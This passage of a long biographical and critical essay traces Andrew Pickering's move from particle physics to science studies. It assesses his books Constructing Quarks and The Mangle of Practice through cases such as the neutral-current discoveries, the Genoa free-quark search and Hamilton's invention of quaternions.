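# Andrew Pickering: from particle physics to the history of cybernetics

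## From particle physics to a chair at Exeter

Andrew Pickering (born 1948) is a British sociologist, historian and philosopher of science, and an emeritus professor at the University of Exeter. He trained as a theoretical particle physicist, gave up physics in the mid-1970s and retrained in Edinburgh as a sociologist of science. Since then he has worked in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make science and technology and how both change society.

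His reputation rests on four books. *Constructing Quarks* (1984) is a history of how physicists came to believe in quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) offers a general theory of scientific work in which instruments and materials act, as people do. *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) is about a handful of British researchers in cybernetics, the science, dating from the 1940s, of feedback and adaptation in animals, machines and organisations. *Acting with the World* (2025) is about the environment and ways of adapting to what nature does instead of trying to overrule it. He told Davenport (2021), in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, "I feel like I've gone from one extreme to the other," comparing the quarks book with the cybernetics one.

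### Out of physics

Pickering gave the fullest account of his early career in an interview before a seminar audience at the University of Aarhus, Denmark, in April 2003, published as *The Science of the Unknowable* (Pickering and Nielsen, 2006). He came to physics more or less by elimination. At school he liked chemistry for its coloured substances, until he met organic chemistry, which smelled. Physics seemed clean and elegant by comparison, and the expansion of British universities made it easy to go on.

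Pickering took a first-class degree in physics at Oxford in 1970, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Andrew Pickering*, an undated web profile whose dates for his two doctorates match university records. Particle physics was the fashionable subject for anyone who wanted to be a "real scientist", as he put it, and he became a theorist because he was no good at experiments. He received his doctorate in theoretical elementary particle physics from University College London in 1973, as Durham University's *Professor Andrew Pickering* (2010) confirms. By his own account, he had a PhD by the age of about 23 but had never particularly wanted one. He spent a postdoctoral year at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen and then another year in Britain.

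In Aarhus he gave two reasons for leaving, isolation and the job market. A theorist who spends the day on quarks, he said, cannot talk about it with anyone outside the office and, unlike an experimenter, has no objects to handle. He called the work a very long detour away from the world. When he later wrote the history of particle physics, he discovered that British universities had offered one job in physics in the ten years or so of his training, and he knew the man who got it. He made the remark to get a laugh and presumably meant one job in his own speciality. He finished his postdoctoral post, went on holiday and did not come back. He dated this to "1975, I think", and added that dropping out still had some of its 1960s respectability, so leaving seemed less mad than it would have in 2003.

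A little later, Pickering was unemployed and looking for work outside universities. He rather liked the idea of a well-paid job in the real world, but programming was the only marketable skill physics had taught him. The only employers he could find for programmers were the Ministry of Defence and its contractors, and he did not want to work for them.

This story is tidy partly because of the question Pickering was answering. His interviewer, Kristian Hvidtfelt Nielsen, had asked him to describe his life in the vocabulary of *The Mangle of Practice*, saying what "resistances" he had met in physics and how sociology had "accommodated" him. Pickering was also looking back nearly thirty years. Still, the account does not flatter him much. His next step began when a friend who had finished a physics PhD a year earlier told him, mistakenly, that there were academic jobs in a field called science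 studies. By the time Pickering learned there were none, he had looked into the field.

### The Edinburgh Science Studies Unit

Britain had two centres of science studies at the time, a group around the sociologist Harry Collins at the University of Bath and the Science Studies Unit at the University of Edinburgh. Pickering chose Edinburgh.

The unit had begun as a teaching project. According to Williams (2016) in *Still growing strong*, the geneticist C. H. Waddington and other Edinburgh scientists, including the physicist Peter Higgs, started an initiative in 1964 to broaden the education of science undergraduates. They were responding to the worry, made famous by C. P. Snow in 1959, that the arts and the sciences had become two separate cultures. The Wolfson Foundation, a charity, funded the first five years from 1966, and the university then took over the cost. The first director was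 David Edge, a radio astronomer who had become a BBC radio producer. Edge hired the sociologist Barry Barnes, the philosopher David Bloor and the historians Gary Werskey and Steven Shapin, and the unit became a research school. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie arrived as a doctoral student in 1972. In *Éloge*, his obituary of Edge, MacKenzie recalled the excitement of the time and how valuable it was for a student to feel part of a shared enterprise.

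The group developed the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK). Sociologists had long written about the institutions, funding and personnel of science. SSK dealt with the content of science, and with why scientists believe one theory rather than another. Sociologists had usually asked this only about errors. They might look, for example, for the bias or interest that had led people to believe in phrenology (the reading of character from the shape of the skull). They didn't look for such causes when a doctrine was true, because the evidence seemed enough to explain why people believed it.

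Bloor rejected this division of labour in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), which set out the Strong Programme, the Edinburgh version of SSK. He required a sociological account of knowledge to be causal, identifying what brought a belief about; impartial, covering true beliefs as well as false ones; symmetrical, explaining both with the same kinds of cause; and applicable to sociology itself. The University of Edinburgh's *Research history* credits Barnes, Bloor and Shapin jointly with the symmetry principle. The preference for causal explanations may owe something to Edge's background. Bloor told Briatte (2007) that Edge, as a trained astronomer, thought scientifically "in some rough sense of the word", and had probably picked people who shared that outlook over those more interested in meaning and interpretation.

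Philosophers objected to the principle of symmetry, under which a sociologist may not explain why somebody came to hold a belief by saying "because it is true". The principle does not imply that true and false beliefs are equally good. Pickering divided its opponents into rationalists, who held that scientific knowledge is special because it conforms to some rule of reason, and realists, who held that it is true because it has some unique connection to the world. Both groups thought that the best explanation of why physicists believe a good theory includes what makes it good. Many philosophers also argued that a description of what scientists actually do cannot refute an account of what it is rational for them to do.

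That last reply seems right, but it does not address Bloor's question about where beliefs come from. The more serious difficulty is how much the social background is supposed to explain. In Pickering's summary of the Edinburgh and Bath position, we have to understand what people believe "in terms of their social background rather than the correspondence to the world". Read strictly, this removes the world from the explanation, and a philosopher could fairly object that what happens in a laboratory presumably has some effect on what the people in it believe.

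The Strong Programme's favourite method, the study of controversies, was meant to deal with this. Suppose two groups of competent scientists disagree about how nature behaves. Nature is the same for both groups, and both are presumably rational, so neither nature nor reason can explain why they differ. The explanation must lie elsewhere, the argument went, and the social roots of belief should be plain to see in a live dispute. This is a clever way of holding nature and reason constant, and it has some force while a dispute lasts. It is less useful for explaining how disputes end. Two groups may start apart for social reasons and then come to agree because one of them was right, and someone who studies only the disagreement will miss that.

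If belief has social causes, one still has to say what they are. The only account Pickering felt he could understand was the "interest model", which he associated with Barnes. It explains why particular people believe a body of knowledge by pointing to the group they belong to and what would benefit that group. His example of how to do this well was Donald MacKenzie's *Statistics in Britain*. Nineteenth-century British statisticians developed their subject in rival ways, with different formulas, and MacKenzie matched the formulas to the social groups that favoured them. As Pickering retold it in Aarhus, the kind of statistics in use today was associated with middle-class people who were trying to turn statistics into a profession, while the competing kind was associated with a more conservative picture of society as an organic whole.

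Pickering thought the match between group and formula plausible and called it a correlation, which is a fair word for it. We would expect such a match if interests shaped the mathematics, but it could also arise for other reasons. People trained together, for example, tend to share both a social position and a set of techniques. The argument therefore depends heavily on the historical detail in each case. The model didn't help Pickering with his own case, particle physics, which looked to him like a small, closed world that outside interests barely reached.

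### From research grants to Illinois

He had planned to take a master's degree in Edinburgh and then find a lectureship, but he did not find one and lived on one research grant after another. He needed some link between his old life and his new one, so he studied his old discipline, first in case studies and then in a book. His colleague Edge had set a precedent by writing a historical sociology of radio astronomy, the field Edge had left, with the sociologist Michael Mulkay. By November 1980 Pickering was publishing on high-energy physics in *Social Studies of Science*, the journal that Edge had co-founded. A group photograph of the unit from the early 1980s, which Williams reprints, shows him in the back row with Shapin.

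His second doctorate, in science studies, dates from 1984, the year that university biographies use. Some references to the thesis, *History of particle physics*, give 1983. Both years are probably correct, if he submitted the thesis in 1983 and received the degree in 1984. He also published *Constructing Quarks* in 1984. Although he trained at Edinburgh, he did not belong wholly to its school. A reading guide to SSK from the University of Cambridge groups him with Shapin and the historian Simon Schaffer as people who combined Edinburgh themes with those of Bath.

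He then left for the United States, first for a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He joined the faculty of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 1985, according to the university's *Andrew R Pickering*, and stayed for 22 years, until 2007. Biographies tend to omit the starting date. From 1987 to 2001 he also directed an interdisciplinary graduate programme there in studies of science, technology, information and medicine. Most of the other dates below come from IKKM's *Andrew Pickering* (2013), a biography from the research institute in Weimar where he spent the winter of 2012–13.

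| Years | Place | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | MIT | Fellow |
| 1985–2007 | University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign | Sociology faculty; programme director 1987–2001 |
| 1986–87 | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | Fellow |
| 1993–94 | Princeton University, history department | Shelby Cullom Davis Fellow |
| 1997–98 | Guggenheim Foundation | Fellow |
| 2002–03 | Science Studies Unit, Edinburgh | Visiting researcher |
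| 2006–07 | Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, Stanford | Fellow |
| From 2007 | University of Exeter | Professor of sociology, later emeritus |
| October–December 2010 | Institute of Advanced Study, Durham | Fellow |
| 2011 | Institute for Advanced Study, Konstanz | Fellow |
| 2011–12 | Kyung Hee University, Seoul | Professor of sociology, alongside Exeter |
| October 2012–March 2013 | IKKM, Weimar | Senior fellow |

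Pickering's chairs were in sociology, but in 2021 he told Davenport that he works "in the history of science and technology, usually with a philosophical edge". His books discuss laboratory papers, machines and engineers of the past rather than surveys or social statistics. He had a case for doing this work in a sociology department. In a project description for 1998–99, which the University of Illinois published, he complained that sociologists had mostly ignored the natural sciences and technology, and had sometimes lapsed into determinism when they did discuss them. He wanted an account of how societies, technologies and sciences shape one another as they develop, which would be hard to write without doing history.

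He also valued historical material as a check on his ideas, saying in Aarhus that the great thing about history or ethnography is that "there's something for your preconceptions to bump into". By his account, the arguments of his books came from trying to make sense of documents and experiments, and he didn't start with a scheme for them to illustrate. We might discount this a little, since scholars seldom admit to starting with a scheme, but at least once he did start with one, the interest model, and gave it up when he had trouble with it.

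Pickering returned to the Edinburgh unit as a guest in 2002–03, with a grant from the US National Science Foundation for his work on the history of cybernetics. Bloor was now the director, and the two saw each other every day but no longer agreed. Pickering said that he understood exactly what Bloor was arguing, having started from the same position, but that he had drifted towards the French sociologist Bruno Latour, whose accounts of science give things a part to play alongside people. He had told Bloor many times that he doubted Bloor could understand Latour at all. When someone in the Aarhus audience asked what drove him to write, Pickering declined to name a single motive. He said that doing so would mean practising "a traditional sociology of knowledge" on himself, with a fixed cause behind the work, and that he preferred to think he learned something from doing it.

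He spent his last year as an Illinois professor at CASBS, a behavioural sciences centre at Stanford. The centre's record of his stay, *Andrew Pickering*, lists *The Cybernetic Brain* as the book connected with it. In 2007 he moved to Exeter, whose sociology department Barnes had joined in 1992. The exact date of his retirement is unclear. *Andrew Pickering*, a page from HKW, the Berlin arts centre where he spoke in 2014, still lists him as a professor, and by February 2021 he was describing himself as emeritus. The Lisbon Architecture Triennale gives his present title as Professor Emeritus of Sociology and Philosophy.

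## Constructing Quarks (1984): how physicists came to accept a new theory

*Constructing Quarks*, which Pickering wrote in Edinburgh, is a history of high-energy physics from 1945 to the early 1980s. Most of it covers the years after 1964, when physicists came to believe in quarks and in a new kind of theory about the forces between particles.

In 1964 theorists proposed that quarks made up protons, neutrons and the other particles affected by the strong nuclear force, which physicists call hadrons. A quark was supposed to have a charge one-third or two-thirds the size of an electron's, unlike any known particle. At the end of the 1960s experimenters at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) found that electrons bounced off nuclei as if the protons and neutrons contained point-like objects, which theorists soon identified with quarks.

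The weak neutral current involves another force, the weak force, which causes radioactive beta decay. When a neutrino hits a nucleus, it can turn into a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Physicists call this a charged current because the neutrino has no electric charge and the muon does. In a neutral-current event, the neutrino stays a neutrino and leaves unseen, and the only trace is a shower of hadrons with no muon. Steven Weinberg (1967) and Abdus Salam (1968) had proposed a theory that united the weak force with electromagnetism and required such events. It was a gauge theory, which derives forces from a symmetry. Few people paid attention until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft proved that physicists could calculate with it to any accuracy without adding ever more parameters.

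### Old physics and new physics

*Constructing Quarks* describes how one tradition of research displaced another. The "old physics" studied common processes, mostly collisions of hadrons at fairly low energies. The "new physics" studied rare ones, such as very violent collisions and the interactions of neutrinos, and explained them with quarks and gauge theories. Pickering denied that evidence had forced the change. In his account, theorists' calculations gave experimenters a reason to look for something, and what the experimenters found gave theorists more to calculate, a relation he called symbiosis. He argued that individual physicists chose their projects by "opportunism in context", taking up whatever let them use the skills they had on the most interesting theories available.

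Pickering had two reasons for holding that "experiment cannot oblige scientists to make a particular choice of theories". First, more than one theory will fit any set of data. Philosophers had accepted this for decades, and because it is a point of logic, we learn little about physics in particular from it. Second, the data depend on fallible judgements about whether the equipment is working and which signals are background. This is a claim about what happens in laboratories, so whether to accept it depends on the case studies.

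### Expertise in place of interests

The interest model did not help Pickering explain such judgements, since no class or profession outside the laboratory stood to gain from one account of neutrinos over another. When he looked at particular controversies, the best explanation he could find was expertise. People tackled the same question with whichever technique they had mastered, so it was not surprising that they came to different answers.

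This is still an explanation in the spirit of the Strong Programme, because skills belong to groups and people acquire them by training. But Pickering noticed that the physicists' expertise was changing while they produced the knowledge it was supposed to explain. Pickering and Nielsen record his conclusion that he could not trace belief to anything fixed and reliably social. I think the difficulty goes a little deeper. A technique spreads partly because it works, and whether it works depends on neutrinos and steel as well as on colleagues. Explaining beliefs by expertise therefore means explaining them partly by the material world.

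### The neutral current at CERN

Neutral currents are the book's best-known case. In 1963 physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, ran neutrino experiments in a small bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. They reported that elastic neutral-current events were less than about 3 per cent as common as the charged kind. They attributed the events without muons in their photographs to neutrons, which neutrinos knock loose from the magnets, floor and structure around a chamber. A neutron leaves no track, so if it enters the liquid and hits a nucleus, the resulting shower looks just like a neutral-current event.

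In *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* (1983), the historian of physics Peter Galison used memoranda, minutes and interviews to trace what happened next. In 1970 many of the same physicists withdrew the 3 per cent limit and published a looser one, of about 8 per cent, for one particular reaction. By then CERN had nearly finished Gargamelle, a bubble chamber almost five metres long. Neutral currents were far down its builders' list of priorities until 't Hooft's proof led theorists to press for a search. Early photographs from 1971 showed energetic events with no muon, but the physicists considered them merely curious.

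The group then changed how it dealt with neutrons. In the older, smaller chambers a neutron could cross the whole tank without hitting anything, so nobody could see neutron events thinning out with distance from the walls. In Gargamelle one could. The chamber was also large enough to catch "associated events", in which a neutrino makes an ordinary muon event and a neutron from it causes a second shower further along. These gave the group a way to estimate the neutrons whose origin it could not see. Suppose that a neutron born in the chamber has an average probability p of causing a visible shower before it leaves. If neutrons are in balance with the neutrino beam, as many entering from the surroundings as escaping, then

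background events / associated events = 1/p − 1.

For a neutron produced a distance L from the far end of the chamber, p is 1 − exp(−L/λ), where λ is the distance a neutron typically travels before it interacts. If p averaged one-half, for instance, there would be one disguised neutron for every associated event. More elaborate versions of the calculation allowed for the shape of the beam, the surrounding matter and the possibility that one neutron sets off a cascade of others. Even so, neutrons could account for no more than a fifth of the excess.

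The group also changed how it compared the two kinds of event. In a neutral-current event, the departing neutrino carries off undetected energy. Earlier experimenters who sorted events by total visible energy were therefore comparing neutral events with charged events from less energetic neutrinos. Those neutrinos are more plentiful, so neutral currents looked rarer than they were. The Gargamelle group measured only the hadrons in both cases. It also threw out events with less than 1 GeV of hadron energy, which the CERN Courier describes as a severe cut intended to keep the number of neutrons small. In March 1973, before subtracting background, the physicists counted 130 neutral candidates and 551 charged events for neutrinos, a ratio of 0.24, and 83 neutral candidates and 191 charged events for antineutrinos, a ratio of 0.43. They announced the discovery on 19 July.

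Pickering thought that physicists could have chosen otherwise. Their procedures supported the absence of neutral currents in the 1960s and their existence in the 1970s, and a determined critic could have found fault with either set of procedures. The neutron simulations relied on assumptions about energies and angles that nobody had measured well. In a companion paper, *Against Putting the Phenomena First* (1984), he wrote that particle physicists accepted the neutral current because they could "ply their trade more profitably" if it was real.

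A good deal of Galison's evidence supports Pickering. Donald Perkins, who had worked on the 1960s experiment, admitted in 1972 that he still could not explain the excess of muonless events in the old data. Another member of the collaboration, Helmut Faissner, later blamed the early result on "mental blocking, by theoretical prejudice, and experimental mischief". The Gargamelle group also did not publish simply because the evidence was complete. Carlo Rubbia, a member of a rival American team, let it be known that his team was close behind, and at least one Gargamelle physicist thought the paper was not yet convincing.

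Physicists also had a serious reason to hesitate. Experiments on the decay of kaons, another kind of hadron, had ruled out neutral currents in some reactions to about one part in a million. When someone raised this at a conference in Bonn that summer, the speaker, George Myatt, called it "a major obstacle" for theories of Weinberg's type. The eventual answer involved a fourth quark, charm, which theorists had proposed in 1970 but few people accepted in 1973. So physicists were accepting neutral currents before they had resolved an apparent contradiction, which required the kind of judgement Pickering described.

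But even a physicist with no interest in gauge theories would have had reasons beyond taste to prefer the new estimate. The new procedure corrected a mistake by comparing like energies, and the larger chamber gave information about neutrons that the small one could not.

### The "alternating" currents at Fermilab

Galison's other experiment, at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory near Chicago, is a harder test for Pickering, because the physicists there nearly chose to reject neutral currents. Their detector originally recorded an event only if a muon came through, so it could not have found neutral currents. They changed this in 1972, after Weinberg telephoned Rubbia to urge a search. They then worried that muons might escape at wide angles, which would make ordinary events look neutral. To catch these muons, they rebuilt the detector in the autumn of 1973, replacing four feet of iron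 that had stopped hadrons with 13 inches of steel. Some hadrons got through the thinner plate and the physicists counted them as muons, so the neutral-current signal disappeared.

| Date | State of the Fermilab experiment | Muonless events per event with a muon |
|---|---|---|
| August 1973 | First detector, first analysis | 0.42 ± 0.08 |
| September 1973 | First detector, more data and a revised correction for lost muons | 0.29 ± 0.09 |
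| November 1973 | Rebuilt detector, antineutrino-rich beam | 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| Winter 1973–74 | Rebuilt detector, full correction for escaping hadrons | up to 0.12–0.15 |

In November the group drafted a paper reporting no sign of neutral currents at the expected level, along with a letter to CERN. Fermilab's director advised waiting, but Rubbia took an unsigned copy of the letter to Geneva. CERN's worried director general summoned the Gargamelle physicists for questioning, and they stood by their result. The Fermilab group had estimated that 13 per cent of hadrons got through the steel, less than half the true figure. Colleagues joked about "alternating neutral currents" when the signal came back after the group had studied the leakage properly.

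David Cline, one of the leaders, had spent much of his career showing that neutral currents did not occur in kaon decays. On 13 December he told his collaborators, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away." In *Experimental Questions* (1993), the philosopher and former physicist Allan Franklin took this as strong evidence against the view that career interests have a major influence on results. Galison drew a similar conclusion in *How Experiments End* (1987).

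Pickering has a partial answer. He had given up fixed interests, and a physicist who makes the most of new opportunities might well drop an old position. His emphasis on expertise even fits Cline rather well. Cline came from bubble-chamber work, where a single clean picture could settle a question, and he distrusted computer simulations. He seems to have been moved most by the fact that five out of twenty candidates had no hint of a muon at a wide angle. But this answer makes the theory too accommodating. Pickering also wrote that scientific communities tend to reject data that conflict with their commitments, so we can explain Cline's change of mind by his opportunities, but could have explained a refusal to change it by his commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, points out that the two criteria need not agree.

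A better defence would be that the group looked for a mistake because its answer clashed with CERN's, and might have stopped looking if the two had agreed. That is plausible, and Galison himself says that the error lasted partly because some of the physicists were finding what they expected. But rivalry can explain only when the group did the calculation, not its result, because the number of hadrons that pass through 13 inches of steel does not depend on whether neutral currents exist. One of the checks used measurements of penetration from earlier, unrelated experiments.

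### Parity violation and the quarrel with Franklin

Franklin's main criticism concerned a later episode. Physicists had known since 1957 that the weak force violates parity, meaning that it distinguishes between a process and its mirror image. The Weinberg–Salam theory predicted that the neutral current would also violate parity and would very slightly rotate the polarisation of light passing through bismuth vapour. In the mid-1970s, groups at Oxford and the University of Washington looked for this rotation and did not find it at the predicted size.

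In 1978 a SLAC group led by Charles Prescott and Richard Taylor tried another method. They fired at deuterium electrons whose spins pointed either along or against their direction of travel, and compared how often each kind scattered. Parity violation would make the rates differ. The asymmetry, the difference between the two rates divided by their sum, was −9.5 × 10⁻⁵ times Q², a measure of how hard the electron is struck. The statistical and systematic uncertainties were each about 10 per cent. At the typical Q² of 1.6 (GeV/c)² the asymmetry is about −0.00015, in line with the theory. Atomic experiments in the Soviet Union and at Berkeley soon also supported the theory.

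Pickering presented the outcome as a decision by physicists to accept SLAC's result and treat the Oxford and Washington results as defective, although nobody had identified a fatal flaw in them. Franklin replied that the physicists had good reasons. The atomic experiments used untried techniques, their systematic errors were about as large as the effect they were meant to detect, and theorists were unsure how much rotation bismuth should produce. The later experiments used a variety of equipment and included more checks. He concluded that the evidence justified the choice, and that Pickering "obviously doubts that science is a reasonable enterprise".

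Pickering quoted that phrase in his reply, *Reason Enough?*, as an example of what was wrong with his critics. He complained that Franklin, Galison and the philosopher Paul Roth had all ignored his actual claims and substituted "a fictional version" that was simply the reverse of their own view, and that they then explained the history of science by a simple notion of reason, detached from any particular situation.

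The sociologist Michael Lynch, in *Allan Franklin's Transcendental Physics* (1991), largely took Pickering's side. He argued that constructivists deny only that evidence compels everyone to accept a single theory, not that evidence is relevant or that scientists have good reasons. Franklin had granted this, since by "compel" he meant only having good reasons for belief. Lynch also objected that Franklin judged the experiments by what physicists concluded afterwards. To show that physicists had good reasons at the time, Franklin would have needed to establish what they thought of the Oxford and Washington results in the late 1970s, and he had supplied only some of that testimony.

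Lynch is right that Franklin's summary is a caricature, but it is not pure invention. In his remark about plying a trade more profitably, Pickering introduces a cause for belief with the words "Quite simply" and leaves out the neutron studies, so a reader could understandably think he considered them irrelevant. Lynch's complaint also doesn't refute Franklin's narrower argument. If one set of experiments has errors as large as the effect and the other does not, a physicist who prefers the second is doing more than following fashion.

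### What survives

Physicists were kinder to the book than this quarrel might suggest. Michael Riordan recommended it heartily in *New Scientist* as "a prodigious piece of scholarship". Hugh Pendleton reviewed it for *Physics Today* in 1985, in *25 years of elementary particles*. He expected his colleagues to be somewhat surprised that Pickering had got the physics right, and he wanted young particle physicists to read the book. He even agreed that theory and experiment reinforce each other and that unfashionable results have trouble getting attention. But he did not accept that historians should never explain a scientific judgement by reference to physical reality. The old physics still gave a better understanding of some common collisions, while the new physics gave a better understanding of the proton's interior, and he supposed that both were useful because each reflected something real.

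That distinction seems about right. The claim that physicists had to use judgement is well supported, and much of the best support comes from Galison. They had to decide which photographs to discard, which simulation to trust, when to stop checking and how long to tolerate the kaon problem. The philosopher Woodward (1989), who also discusses neutral currents, thought that philosophers should pay more attention to observations about the craft of experiment, and that these could be separated from the "more grandiose conclusions" about relativism.

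Physics could certainly have turned out differently in the short run. Had Fermilab published its November draft, the dispute might have lasted for years, and Gargamelle's physicists might have had a miserable time. It is much less clear that physicists could have permanently settled on a world without neutral currents. By June 1974 other American groups were reporting them as well. In 1983 CERN found the W particle, which carries the charged weak force. One experiment measured its mass at 81 ± 5 GeV, against a prediction of 82 ± 2.4 GeV. Pickering could say, correctly, that physicists built the machine to look for the W, but that did not determine the particle's mass.

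To make the stronger claim convincing, Pickering would need to describe an alternative physics that explains the muonless events, the SLAC asymmetry and the mass of the W about as well as the accepted theory does. He doesn't offer one. It may be unfair to expect this of a single historian, when thousands of physicists have spent their careers developing the accepted theory, but without such an alternative his claim remains only a possibility.

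## The Mangle of Practice (1995): how scientists, machines and ideas change together

At Illinois, Pickering stopped looking for a fixed cause of scientists' beliefs, whether interests or expertise. *The Mangle of Practice* is a general account of scientific work, in which instruments, theories, aims and the organisation of research groups can all change during one project. Pickering developed this account through four cases: the bubble chamber, the search for isolated quarks, a piece of nineteenth-century algebra and the automation of machine tools.

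Some of the book's philosophy comes from William James, the American pragmatist, who held that a true idea is one that works. When Pickering was at MIT in 1985, colleagues recommended that he read James. "James is my real hero," Pickering said in *Andy Pickering*, a 2022 interview for The Santiago Boys, a podcast about cybernetics in Chile. In a 1993 article, also titled *The Mangle of Practice*, he quoted James's remark that experience has ways of "boiling over" and making us correct our formulas.

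### Resistance and accommodation

The article is about Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber at the University of Michigan in 1952. Glaser wanted to study rare "strange" particles. The usual detector was the cloud chamber, a tank of vapour in which droplets form along a particle's path. A denser substance would give the particles more to hit, so he tried various liquids and solids. Most showed no tracks. Pickering calls each failure a resistance, "a block on the path to some goal", and each change Glaser made in response an accommodation. The mangle of practice is the repeated cycle of resistance and accommodation.

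Glaser next wanted to use his chamber on cosmic rays, which arrive unpredictably. He wired it to a second detector meant to trigger it when a particle came through, and again got no tracks. After several more attempts he concluded that the chamber took longer to expand than the tracks lasted. He gave up cosmic rays and moved to accelerators, where particles arrive on schedule. There he built a chamber filled with liquid xenon, which also showed nothing until he added ethylene. This success led physicists to replace the theory of bubble formation he had relied on.

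Glaser had wanted to save cosmic-ray physics partly so that he could keep working in peace, away from the "factory environment" of the big machines. In 1950–52 he had one graduate student and $2,000, but the xenon project employed nine people and cost about $50,000 in salaries and equipment. He later joined an even larger team at Berkeley, disliked it and left physics for molecular biology.

An SSK historian could explain a good deal of this by Glaser's attachment to small-scale science. Pickering agreed that the attachment guided him, but pointed out that Glaser had to discover as he went how large a team he would tolerate, and that he would probably have kept working on a small scale if the trigger had worked. So the behaviour of a tank of liquid helped to shape a social arrangement. This is Pickering's main addition to SSK, whose practitioners had written little about how instruments might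 change social arrangements.

He also distinguished resistance from constraint. Sociologists often describe social norms as constraints that exist whether or not anyone runs into them, like the walls of a prison. A resistance appears only when somebody tries to do something. Glaser, for instance, had found that the inside of a bubble chamber must be extremely clean. A. J. Schwemin, a technician at Berkeley, ignored this and built a fairly large "dirty" chamber, with joints between metal and glass, and it worked quite well.

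The name comes from the old-fashioned machine for squeezing water out of washing. Pickering admitted that the comparison soon breaks down, since a real mangle returns the same shirts that went in. He later preferred another phrase from the book, "the dance of agency", for the back-and-forth in which scientists set up an apparatus, watch what it does and set it up differently.

Theory still has a place in Pickering's account. Pickering and Nielsen record that he told his audience in Aarhus he had never argued that representing the world was a waste of time. He objected to studying theories as if they were cut off from what people do with instruments. Glaser's explanation of the failed trigger, for example, came out of his difficulties, and he used it to decide what to try next.

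### The search for free quarks

Physicists came to believe in quarks without ever isolating one. A speck of matter containing a single quark would have a charge that differed from a whole multiple of the electron's charge, e, by one-third of e. Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment could measure charges that small, but it used the same electric field to hold up the drop and to measure its charge, which limited each measurement to about 10⁻¹¹ grams of matter.

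*The Elusive Quark* (Europhysics News, 1977) describes how Giacomo Morpurgo and his collaborators at Genoa got round this. A magnetic field weakly repels graphite, so they could float a graphite grain between magnets and use the electric field only for the measurement. Two metal plates applied a field E, which pushed a grain of charge q sideways with a force qE. They could use grains 100 times heavier than Millikan's drops, and they gained another factor of 100 by reversing the field in time with the grain's natural swing, so that small pushes added up. An ordinary grain gains or loses charge in whole units, so it can always reach zero charge and stop responding to the field, whereas a grain containing one quark would always keep a charge of at least a third of a unit.

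Pickering (2023) returned to the episode in an essay on agency. He dated the experiments from the mid-1970s, about ten years too late, since the Genoa group had started in 1965. He was interested in how often the grains surprised the people measuring them. Early on, the physicists got credible results only by moving the plates further apart, although theory indicated that the plates should be as close together as possible, presumably because close plates give a stronger and more even field.

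There turned out to be a good physical reason for moving them. An uneven electric field exerts a force even on a neutral grain, because it pulls the grain's positive and negative charges slightly apart. This force depends on how E² varies from place to place. Suppose that the experimenters apply a field that alternates between +A and −A, and that the metal plates have a small, steady stray field S of their own. Then

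E² = A² ± 2AS + S².

The first and last terms stay the same when the applied field reverses, so they do not make the grain swing. The middle term changes sign with the applied field, as the force on a real charge does, so a neutral grain can look charged. Changing the distance between the plates alters the stray field but not any real charge. According to Europhysics News, this was the only way to check for the effect.

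The group then moved to steel spheres of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ grams. A sphere would show zero charge in the evening and, after hanging overnight, about one-third of a unit, the value the physicists were looking for. But the signal had grown slowly, and the sphere had not gained or lost any charge. They suspected that the sphere was turning slightly, so they switched to steel cylinders and spun them. In five cylinders of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ grams, they found no fractional charge larger than 0.1e.

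Pickering concluded that action comes before knowledge, since the Genoa physicists moved the plates first and understood later. That seems right about the plates, but the physicists could then use their understanding to criticise other experiments. In 1977 a group at Stanford reported fractional charges on small niobium spheres. The Stanford plates were a fixed distance apart and the spheres did not spin, and the Genoa physicists were certain that they would have seen many false quarks under those conditions. They could make this criticism because they had learned something general about stray fields and rotation that applied beyond their own apparatus.

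Pickering had to explain why some equipment did work reliably. The magnets at Genoa held up the grains day after day, and most televisions work. He later called such arrangements islands of stability, meaning configurations of people and things that act reliably for a time. In his view they are rare and hard to find, and both science and everyday life depend on them. The philosopher Finn Collin, in *Andrew Pickering and the mangle of practice*, describes the same process as "machinic capture", in which scientists first get an apparatus to run reliably and then use it to observe and measure.

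### Hamilton's quaternions

In his chapter on the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, Pickering asked why concepts are not simply putty in our hands. It is easy to see how a steel sphere can frustrate a physicist, but mathematicians invent their own symbols, so one might expect them to have an easier time. Hersh (2006) later reprinted the chapter in *18 Unconventional Essays on the Nature of Mathematics*.

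Someone trained in algebra writes a(b + c) as ab + ac without deciding to, and Pickering called the force of such habits disciplinary agency. He divided the invention of new mathematics into three stages. The mathematician chooses a way to extend an old system (bridging), carries the old rules over to the new one (transcription), and settles whatever the old rules leave open (filling). Bridging and filling are free moves, while transcription is forced by the mathematician's training.

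Hamilton began with complex numbers, x + iy, where i² = −1. Each one corresponds to a point in a plane, and when we multiply two of them, we multiply their distances from the origin. He wanted the same for space. The obvious bridge is a triple, x + iy + jz, with j² = −1 as well. Anyone trained in algebra can now square it:

(x + iy + jz)² = x² − y² − z² + 2ixy + 2jxz + 2ijyz.

The first five terms are fine. They form a new triple, and its squared length is

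(x² − y² − z²)² + (2xy)² + (2xz)² = (x² + y² + z²)²,

which is just what the geometry requires. The trouble is 2ijyz. It belongs to none of the three directions, and the length is already correct without it.

In ordinary algebra the order of multiplication makes no difference, which is how we arrived at 2ijyz. Strictly, the term is (ij + ji)yz, because one product comes from each order. If ji = −ij, it vanishes. Hamilton therefore gave up the rule that ab = ba. One could also get rid of the term by setting ij equal to zero, but that fails as soon as we multiply two different triples:

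(a + ib + jc)(x + iy + jz) = (ax − by − cz) + i(ay + bx) + j(az + cx) + ij(bz − cy).

The sum of the squares of the first three coefficients now falls short of (a² + b² + c²)(x² + y² + z²) by (bz − cy)², the square of the coefficient of ij. So the product has the right length if ij is a separate direction, at right angles to the others. Hamilton called it k. The rule ji = −ij then gives k² = ijij = −i²j² = −1, and the triple has become a set of four numbers, a quaternion.

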